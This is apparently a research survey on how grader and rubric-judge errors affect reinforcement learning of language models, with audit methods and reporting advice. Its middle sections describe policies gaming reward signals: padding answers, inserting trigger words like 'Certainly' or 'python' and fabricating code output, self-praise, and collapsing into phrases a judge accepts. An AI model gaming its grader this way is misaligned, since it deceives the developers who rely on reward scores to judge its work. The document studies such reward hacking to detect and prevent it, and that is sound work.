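The rubrics help explain the pattern. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that reward it for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell slightly. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Under such a rubric, adding a relevant-sounding paragraph may earn points and seldom loses any, even if part of it is false.

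This is specification error, though a stronger judge still reduced the overall loss of quality. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one.

The comparison is less clean than it sounds because the judges without the rubric still had general criteria. Their instructions named five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and told them to pay special attention to false claims. They also scored correctness by the number of errors, so a longer response would score lower even if the same share of its claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses meeting more "contains" criteria had more false claims but not a higher proportion of them. The policy seems to have become wordier without making errors at a higher rate, but a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements.

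The obvious fix is to add penalties for errors and padding, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it. Gunjal and colleagues found that pitfall criteria made no difference, but this is weak evidence against the fix. They measured the result on HealthBench, where about three-quarters of the weight is also for including certain content.

### Planted biases and changing rubrics

Researchers can't easily study how a policy finds a judge's weaknesses without knowing what they are. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately introduced known weaknesses. One judge scored each response against its rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the response had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, a blessing, or praise of itself. For each feature, they trained a small model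 on each of two sets of prompts, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

The time before exploitation began varied widely. On the medical prompts, it began at step 68 for blessings, step 91 for certain words and step 460 for self-praise. Features that appeared more often in good responses early in training tended to be exploited sooner. This makes sense, because ordinary training on good responses makes those features more common before the policy has learned anything about the bonus. The pattern rests on six runs. The bonus of 0.5 is also large, since Wang and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as success, but the features were exploited in the same order when they varied the bonus.

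The two runs without exploitation are not very reassuring, because the policy may not have produced the feature often enough for the bonus to reinforce it. A judge can seem safe for hundreds of steps and still have a flaw that the policy will exploit later. Exploitation can lower performance considerably. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8%, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4%, and the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1%.

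Wang and colleagues also built an agent that compares early and late responses in the training logs without access to the separate rewards. It located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average, while monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six cases.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make shortcuts less rewarding by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion earns reward every time. They drop the same criteria for all responses to a prompt. Otherwise, one response might earn its score for the ratio and another for the inventories, and comparing the scores would mean little. If two criteria are near duplicates and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time, so they also tested a version that removes similar criteria together.

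GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a stronger model was used to measure quality. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy on two benchmarks.

| | Best score, full rubric | Best score, half dropped | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

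Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200. A developer who checked it occasionally with the stronger judge and stopped there would have done better than one who kept training with dropout (57.4%). Dropout also leaves the criteria's relative influence unchanged on average, so it cannot add a missing penalty or correct a criterion that the judge always misreads.

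### Overall judgments and preference models

An overall judgment can reflect things nobody listed in the rubric. A judge that reads the whole response can notice that it contradicts itself, leaves the answer until the third page, or gives the right ratio and then draws the wrong conclusion. It can also weigh a fault in context, whereas a rubric's fixed weight is the same for every response. This may be why Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by letting the judge combine the criteria, and why a single verdict from Dash and colleagues' larger judge did as well as a checklist. Overall judgment is also how Mahmoud and colleagues found that their rubrics were incomplete.

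The drawback is that nobody can see the reasons for the score. A response about the company's liquidity might get 6 out of 10 because the ratio is wrong, the tone is stiff, or the judge wanted a longer answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, that overall scores collapse several qualities into one coarse signal. When such a reward rises during training, a developer cannot tell which quality has improved. With a rubric, she can at least see if, say, all the gains are in completeness.

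A preference model has the same weakness and adds another. Developers usually fit its scores r so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so you can't tell from a score whether a response is good enough, or even correct. If both responses divide liabilities by assets, people may still prefer the better-written one, and the model learns to reward the writing. Gunjal and colleagues note that preference models tend to pick up on length, formatting and the habits of the people who compared the responses. A rubric can reward the same things, as the 5,778-character answers show, but the rubric's author can find the criteria responsible by reading it.

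## How much grader error training can tolerate

Every grader described so far makes mistakes. If the mistakes are random, a developer can predict much of their effect on training from the false-positive and false-negative rates, but those rates predict the effect poorly if the policy can learn what triggers a mistake.

### The grader as a noisy channel

Suppose a grader's mistakes depend only on whether a response is good, and on nothing else about it. The grader then works like a bad telephone line, where the intended reward goes in and a wrong reward sometimes comes out. Write r* for the intended reward (1 for a good response, 0 for a bad one), r for the reward the policy receives, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. A bad response earns FPR on average, and a good one earns 1 − FNR. One formula covers both:

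$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

J is Youden's index, the share of good responses accepted minus the share of bad ones accepted. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which is FPR + J × mean(r*) in expectation. That leaves

$$J\,\big(r^* - \text{mean}(r^*)\big)$$

The constant FPR has cancelled, and what remains is the intended signal multiplied by J.

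A lenient grader that accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones has a J of 0.6, and so does a strict grader that accepts 60% of good responses and no bad ones. In a group with three good responses out of eight, the lenient grader's average reward is (3 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3)/8 = 0.525, so a good response is 0.375 above the average and a bad one is 0.225 below it. The strict grader's average is 3 × 0.6/8 = 0.225, and the differences are again +0.375 and −0.225. A perfect grader would give differences of +0.625 and −0.375, and both imperfect graders give 0.6 times those.

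### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a policy over many updates. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the average advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ. If p is the probability that the policy answers a prompt badly and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case, with one kind of good response and one kind of bad, p changes at the rate

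$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, bad responses become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, bad responses become more common until they replace the good ones. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, and if the policy never writes a good response, it learns nothing.

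Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that when J is positive, errors slow training but don't change where the policy ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. But this assumes training doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the policy settles at a mixture of good and bad responses that depends on J, so a noisier grader produces a worse policy however long training lasts.

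To test the prediction, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, without the penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Good responses accepted | Bad responses accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
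| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the formula predicts. The runs stopped while the gaps were still wide, so they don't show whether noisy training eventually catches up. The fall at J = −0.1 is also much steeper than a J so close to zero should cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies write longer responses, which hit the length limit and get a reward of 0 even if they were heading toward a correct answer.

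### Why false positives cost more at the same J

Of the two runs with a J of 0.3, the one whose grader made only false negatives gained 3.2 points, and the one whose grader made only false positives gained 1.8. Dividing by σ can explain the difference. The table gives J/σ, the average lead of a good response over a bad one, for the lenient and strict graders with a J of 0.6.

| Share of the policy's responses that are good | Lenient (accepts 90% and 30%) | Strict (accepts 60% and 0%) |
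|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 2.53 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.20 |

When good responses are rare, most of what the lenient grader accepts is bad, while everything the strict grader accepts is good. Once more than about 58% of responses are good, the lenient grader gives the stronger signal, because its rewards vary less than the strict grader's and dividing by a smaller σ gives a larger advantage. Rad and colleagues' model started with 12.8% good responses, where the strict grader works better. They also cite their formula's long-run rates in support of the measurement, but those rates favor the grader with false positives. The share of bad responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader makes no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if it does.

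The table overstates the strict grader's advantage when groups are small. If 10% of responses are good, the strict grader accepts 6% of all responses, so it rejects every response in 61% of groups of eight, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Accounting for this reduces the strict grader's signal from about twice the lenient grader's to about 1.3 times. A developer whose policy mostly fails should still prefer the strict grader, but larger groups will help realize its advantage.

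### Random errors in code

Plesner and colleagues also flipped test results at random during training on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. They measured success as the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, less a small penalty for badly formatted answers. With correct test results, Qwen3 8B scored 89.0% late in training. The score stayed within 1 point of that when they flipped the results of 5% to 20% of groups. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40%. Flipping 20% of passes and 20% of failures gives a J of 0.6.

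These estimates are rough because each setting had only three to six runs. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 5% it is wider, from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 2.7. The results are consistent with no loss, but also with a loss that a developer would care about.

The flips in these runs reversed the results for every response in a group at once. Flipping 10% of the results one response or one test at a time did more damage, even though J was 0.8 in every case.

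| What each flip reversed, at 10% noise | Final score, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% |
| All test results for the whole group | 88.3% |
| One test for the whole group | 88.1% |
| All test results for one response | 86.3% |
| One test for one response | 85.2% |

Reversing every verdict in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens to 10% of groups, 80% of the signal remains on average, because the reversed groups cancel out an equal share of the correct ones. If the grader instead misjudges each response independently with a probability of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong verdict. Independent errors can also create a signal where there should be none. If all eight responses are correct, reversing the whole group gives eight equal rewards and no update, but reversing one verdict gives a correct response an advantage of −2.65. This matters more as the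 policy improves, because more groups consist entirely of correct responses.

Most settings in the table had only two runs, but the direction of the result is plausible, and it limits how broadly the 20% tolerance applies. Few real graders reverse all their verdicts on a prompt. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a prompt came up, so no mistake was permanent.

In other experiments, training tolerated fewer random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length,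 penalized drift from the original model and did not limit the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training setup caused part of the loss.

### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key causes the same error every time the prompt comes up. If the key for the current ratio is 7.31, no response will match it, every reward will be 0, and the policy will learn nothing from the prompt. If the key is 0.668, the result of dividing liabilities by assets, the grader will reward every response that makes that common mistake.

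In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang used wrong answers of this kind as labels, which Gupta and Joshi say came from the model itself. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The trained models also did worse than the untrained one when they had several attempts at each problem. Reliably wrong labels were hard to produce, and 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct because the original key was incomplete or the checker had misjudged them.

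In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues replaced varying shares of the correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, mostly with 2,048 prompts, and kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong labels, while Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles got worse at 50% and above.

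J helps explain how a policy can tolerate so many wrong labels. Suppose all prompts are equally hard and the most common mistake accounts for 40% of a model's wrong answers. If 70% of the labels are wrong, the grader accepts 30% of correct responses and 0.7 × 40% = 28% of wrong ones, so J is still positive, at 0.02. With random flips, J would already reach zero at 50%. But when all labels are wrong, J is clearly negative and the formula predicts a collapse, and the loss of 9.8 points is much milder than that. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out what a policy learns on one prompt and uses on another, such as how to lay out a solution.

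Rahman and colleagues link the differences between models to how quickly they memorize. When trained on only eight problems, the smallest Llama model took 55 steps to come within 1% of its highest reward, while a small Qwen model with extra training on mathematical text took 302. Llama's reasoning also supported its correct answers less often than Qwen's did. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing the labels. After training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions, a Llama model learned even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Training on final solutions without the reasoning helped much less.

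The results behind the claims "an imperfect verifier is good enough" and "noisy data is destructive" differ little at low error rates. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points at 10% error lies within Plesner and colleagues' interval at 20%. At higher rates, the two claims concern different kinds of error. Random flips that change at every step partly cancel out, while a wrong label rewards the same mistake throughout training.

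The results of Zhu and Kang are harder to reconcile with those of Rahman and colleagues, who used much the same kind of label. Zhu and Kang stress a loss that grows steadily from 10% wrong labels, while Rahman and colleagues stress robustness up to 30% or even 70%. Part of the difference is in wording, because a loss of 1 or 2 points can be called "close to" the result with correct labels. The choice of prompts may also matter. The source of Zhu and Kang's labels is in some doubt too, since *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes them as another model's mistakes.

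### Cheap judges

Injected errors are easy to control, but developers usually want to know whether a cheaper judge is good enough. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared judges on rubrics for medical questions from HealthBench and for legal and financial questions from PRBench. They screened 52 models and chose 12 as training judges for small Qwen policies. They used a reference panel of three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to measure each judge's accuracy and to score the trained policies.

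A judge's agreement with the panel poorly predicted how well the policy it trained would perform. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, trained a policy that scored 0.45. Very weak judges did harm, however. The smallest policy ended well below its starting point when trained with a judge whose F1 score was only 0.54.

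Gemma 4 26B costs about $0.45 per 1,000 graded medical responses, while Claude Opus 4.6, as the panel used it, costs $133.20. Averaged over all subjects, policies trained with Gemma came within 1 point of the best judge's policy and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Choosing instead the cheapest judge that agreed with the panel at least 80% of the time gave an average gap of 2.7 points. On one set of medical questions, that gap was 6.2 points, and the policy achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

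These figures somewhat overstate how well the cheap judges work. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing how the policies trained with it performed, so a developer who picks a judge in advance may get worse results. They never trained a policy with a panel member as the judge, so we don't know how much better an expensive judge would have been. And if Gemma shares some of the panel's biases, a policy that learned to score well with Gemma would also score well with the panel.

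Selecting a judge by its agreement score is risky because judges with the same score can produce very different policies. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B both had F1 scores of about 0.76 as judges. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but when Qwen3 8B judged a policy that had started as the same model, the policy ended training worse than it began.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem in training runs by Yan and colleagues, who built VerifyBench. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Because half of VerifyBench's responses are correct, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. If those errors had been random, the policy should have improved.

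### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A random error is equally likely for every good response, and equally likely for every bad one. A systematic error depends on something in the prompt or the response, such as a word, a format or a number close to the right one. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones, so the systematic error rates change during training.

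The experiment used sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. Each run added one kind of error to that checker and trained two small models for 500 steps. The models started at about 20% accuracy.

| Checker used in training | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
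| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo had not caught up by the end of training when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also did little harm in most cases, because a policy can learn to give correct answers in a form the checker accepts. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both went on to learn arithmetic. But if a checker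 rejects every answer in some subject, whatever its form, the policy can't learn that subject from it.

Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a tolerance, almost every response passed by about step 50, which left almost no difference in reward to learn from. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the policy put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic and then stopped improving. When "python" triggered them, the policy learned to write code and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic. The pattern was the same in a 32-billion-parameter model and in repeated runs.

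A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance by accepting near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided one, but training with it produced a worse policy because it consistently rewarded errors in one direction. The same could happen with a current ratio if a checker accepted 1.6 but not 1.4.

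### When a policy will exploit an error

A policy will exploit a false positive if it produces the trigger often enough and gains from doing so. Suppose responses with the trigger are correct with probability a, responses without it are correct with probability b, and the grader accepts a wrong response that contains the trigger with probability s. The trigger pays as long as

$$a + s(1-a) > b$$

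If responses containing "python" are nearly always wrong, a is close to 0 and the condition becomes s > b. When the checker always accepts the word, s is 1, and using the word increases expected reward until the policy gets every sum right without it. When the checker accepts the word only half the time, that advantage disappears once the policy gets half its sums right without it. This fits what Egashira and colleagues found when they varied s. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word and learned almost normally. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about step 100.

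How often the policy triggers a grader's error matters because training can only reinforce what the policy writes. One instruction-tuned model never produced the word "python" during training, so a checker with a flaw triggered by that word worked as well as an exact one. A rare trigger may also have little effect if honest answers improve before it becomes common, because using it would then add little reward.

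Whether an exploited error also ruins the policy depends on what comes with the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger t would get from an exact checker:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage based on true correctness. In a group with three correct responses out of eight, each correct response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. C is +0.26 if the trigger appears in one correct and one wrong response, and −0.77 if it appears in two wrong ones.

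They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

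The phrases with a positive value appear in sound arithmetic, so rewarding them stopped the policy from improving but did not destroy it. The last two phrases were almost equally bad signs, but only the one that was about twice as common at the start came to dominate the policy's output. The policy ended up repeating the prompt, which contains "reason step by step", instead of answering it.

Occasional access to an exact checker helped somewhat. When it was used at one step in ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the checker at every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

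These triggers are artificial and the task is simple, but real judges have failed in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept phrases that merely announce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. The weak rubric judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs also fits this pattern.

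Not every systematic false positive leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already present in the tests for a set of programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Unlike a word that works everywhere, a gap in the tests for one problem may not help the policy on the next. The developer would still have overestimated the policy's progress by about 8 points.

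### Rewarding the majority answer

A reward for matching the policy's own majority answer needs no answer key. Early in training, this reward is correct more often than the majority answer it uses as a label. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose eight responses to the question about the current ratio are all wrong, with two agreeing on 0.668 and the other six all different. The label, 0.668, is wrong, but the reward still correctly rejects the other six responses.

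This accuracy depends on wrong answers being scattered, and training reduces the scatter. The grader rewards agreement, which a policy can produce by giving the same answer every time. The reward makes 0.668 more common, so next time three or four responses may agree on it. Once all eight agree, they all pass, the advantages are zero, and the reward can't lead the policy back to 1.497. For such a prompt, J is negative from the start, because the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones.

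Short runs on small sets of problems can still improve a model. One raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. Longer runs on ordinary training sets tend to collapse. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. In another, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The training reward rose in both. Rahman and colleagues found that only models specialized in mathematics improved with this reward. A general Qwen model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers led to collapse in every setting they tried.

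Average accuracy can hide the problems a model stops solving. Across three models in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training on the majority answer made the models stop solving 21.6% of problems and newly solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. Majority training can raise the average by making a policy reliable on problems it already tended to get right, even as the policy stops finding the answers to others. A small amount of outside evidence changes the result considerably. When a program accepted the majority answer only if a formal proof supported it, one model's average accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.6% for training on correct answers.

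### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded responses at random. J is zero for such a reward, so the policy should not improve. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B nevertheless gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

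Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much an update can benefit from changing a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but one at 0.9 never does, because its probability would have to reach 1.08. The limit therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. In this model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often leads to correct answers.

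Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that could not have been in its training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and they attribute such gains to the strength of the original model rather than to clipping.

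Memorization best explains why the gain was large on an old benchmark and small on a new one. But memorization alone doesn't explain why random rewards would bring out the memorized answers. Something like clipping must also play a part, and that part of the explanation is still disputed.

The dispute also weakens some of the evidence for tolerance. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and many test it on old mathematics problems. Lv and colleagues also used a Qwen model and old mathematics problems to get their score of 72.0% with 40% of rewards flipped. A developer can check whether the grader contributed to a gain by training a second copy of the policy on random rewards. If the second copy improves as much as the first, the gain can't be attributed to the grader.

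## Measuring a grader's errors and correcting for them

In most experiments on noisy rewards, researchers know the error rates because they injected the errors themselves. A developer with a real grader has to estimate the rates by regrading a sample of responses with a more reliable method. She can then try to adjust the training to correct for the errors.

### An audit, step by step

The responses should come from the policy itself, because a grader that does well on other models' answers may do badly on the policy's. The developer should sample accepted and rejected responses separately, because if the policy rarely passes, a single random sample will contain too few accepted responses to measure how often the grader wrongly accepts. The auditor should not see the grader's verdicts.

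Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses about companies' liquidity, one per prompt, and the grader passes 400 and fails 600. Accountants regrade 200 of the passes and 200 of the failures, chosen at random.

| | Audited | Grader was wrong | Share wrong | 95% interval | Errors among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 passes | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% | about 24 |
| 600 failures | 200 | 30 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% | about 90 |

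So about 24 passes are bad and 376 are good, while about 90 failures are good and 510 are bad. That makes 534 bad responses and 466 good ones in all, which gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{24}{534} = 4.5\%, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{90}{466} = 19.3\%, \qquad J = 1 - 0.045 - 0.193 = 0.76$$

With samples of this size, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 7.6%, the false-negative rate from 14.7% to 25.0%, and J from 0.70 to 0.82.

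The 6% and the 4.5% are both based on the same 24 bad responses that passed, but they are shares of different totals. The 6% is the share of passes that are bad, which the developer can use to judge how far to trust a pass. The 4.5% is the share of bad responses that pass, and J depends on this rate. The 6% changes with the policy even if the grader stays the same. If only 100 of the next 1,000 responses are good, the grader will pass about 81 good ones and 40 bad ones, so about a third of the passes will be bad.

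Published error rates do not always use the same denominator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge made 168 false positives and 81 false negatives on 500 answers to competition problems. The paper gives these as 33.6% and 16.2%, which are shares of all 500 answers. If the model got about 52% of the problems right, as its score elsewhere in the paper suggests, the judge accepted 70% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones, so J would be about zero.

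The audit should also take only one response per prompt, because a grader that misjudges one response to a prompt tends to misjudge others to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to one prompt. At that correlation, 200 responses from 25 prompts provide about as much information as 200/(1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 42 independent responses.

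An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 100 of a judge's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. They conclude that its error rate is at most 3%, because a judge with a 3% error rate would make no mistakes in 100 verdicts only about 5% of the time. They had already used one sample to find the judge's mistakes and revise its instructions, so they drew a new one for the next check, since the old sample would have made the revised judge look too good. If the sample contains no responses of the relevant kind, the error rate is unknown, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends reporting it as not available instead of as zero.

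### Who audits the auditor

The calculation assumes the accountants' verdicts are correct. Plesner and colleagues distinguish three levels of grader. The highest is an ideal grader that is always right, which nobody has. Reference graders, such as human experts or leading models, come next but are too expensive to use throughout training. The training grader, at the lowest level, supplies the rewards. An audit measures how often the training grader agrees with a reference grader, and both can be wrong.

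An auditor's own mistakes matter most when the grader is accurate. Of the 200 audited passes, about 188 are good. If the accountants wrongly marked 3% of good responses as bad, about six of the 12 errors in the table would be false alarms, and the developer would think the grader accepted about twice as many bad responses as it does.

If two accountants independently regrade the same responses, how often they disagree gives a lower limit on their error rate. Suppose they disagree on 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts about a well-defined criterion. One of them must be wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both may misread a criterion in the same way.

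Judges also make many of the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. A majority vote among such judges therefore removes fewer errors than it would if they were independent, and methods for weighting their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. If a confident tone leads both the grader and the auditor to accept the same wrong answers, the audit will miss those false positives and underestimate their rate.

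One safeguard is to use an auditor that works differently from the grader. Someone who recalculates the ratio from the accounts is unlikely to share a judge's bias toward fluent prose. When a model does the auditing, people should check its disagreements with the grader and also some of its agreements, because errors the two share appear only among the agreements. Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 criteria graded by Claude Opus 4.6, one of their reference judges. The experts found no errors, but in a sample this small the error rate could still be as high as 6%.

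### Errors that grow during training

A grader's accuracy can change during training even if the grader stays the same, because the policy's responses change. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A judge that catches only 17% of wrong responses has a J of at most 0.17, even if it accepts every correct response.

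The same judge rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Once the policy has mastered the easy problems, most of what it learns comes from the hard ones, where the judge is least accurate.

These figures compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training, so Gupta and Joshi treat the decline as a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer. The evidence for some other graders is more direct. A model that scored individual reasoning steps lost accuracy as training proceeded, and the weak rubric judge in the medical runs wrongly credited a growing share of new criteria.

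An audit before training can make the worse of two graders look better. Egashira and colleagues tested a one-sided and a two-sided tolerance, and such an audit would have made the one-sided tolerance look better. The false-positive rate later approached 100% with both, which a second audit would have revealed.

A developer should therefore repeat the audit on new responses, particularly when the training reward rises but the score on a trusted test does not. With samples like those in the example, a difference in J of less than about 0.09 between two audits could be due to chance. Random samples also often miss rare flaws. If one pass in 500 contains a phrase that fools the judge, a sample of 200 passes has a 67% chance of missing it, and the policy may still learn to use the phrase. To find such flaws early, developers have to deliberately try to fool the grader.

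### What to report

Papers rarely describe their graders well enough for others to reproduce the graders' errors, so Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what every training study should report.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version, settings for extracting answers, and the share of responses it can process; separately, the grader for the final evaluation |
| Grader errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool a judge |
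| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward; the final model as well as the best one; success with several attempts as well as one; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one family of models; runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model; results for individual problems |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the rewards are correct, not only how often the majority answer is |
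| Data | An audit of the reference answers; the grader's verdicts and the code |

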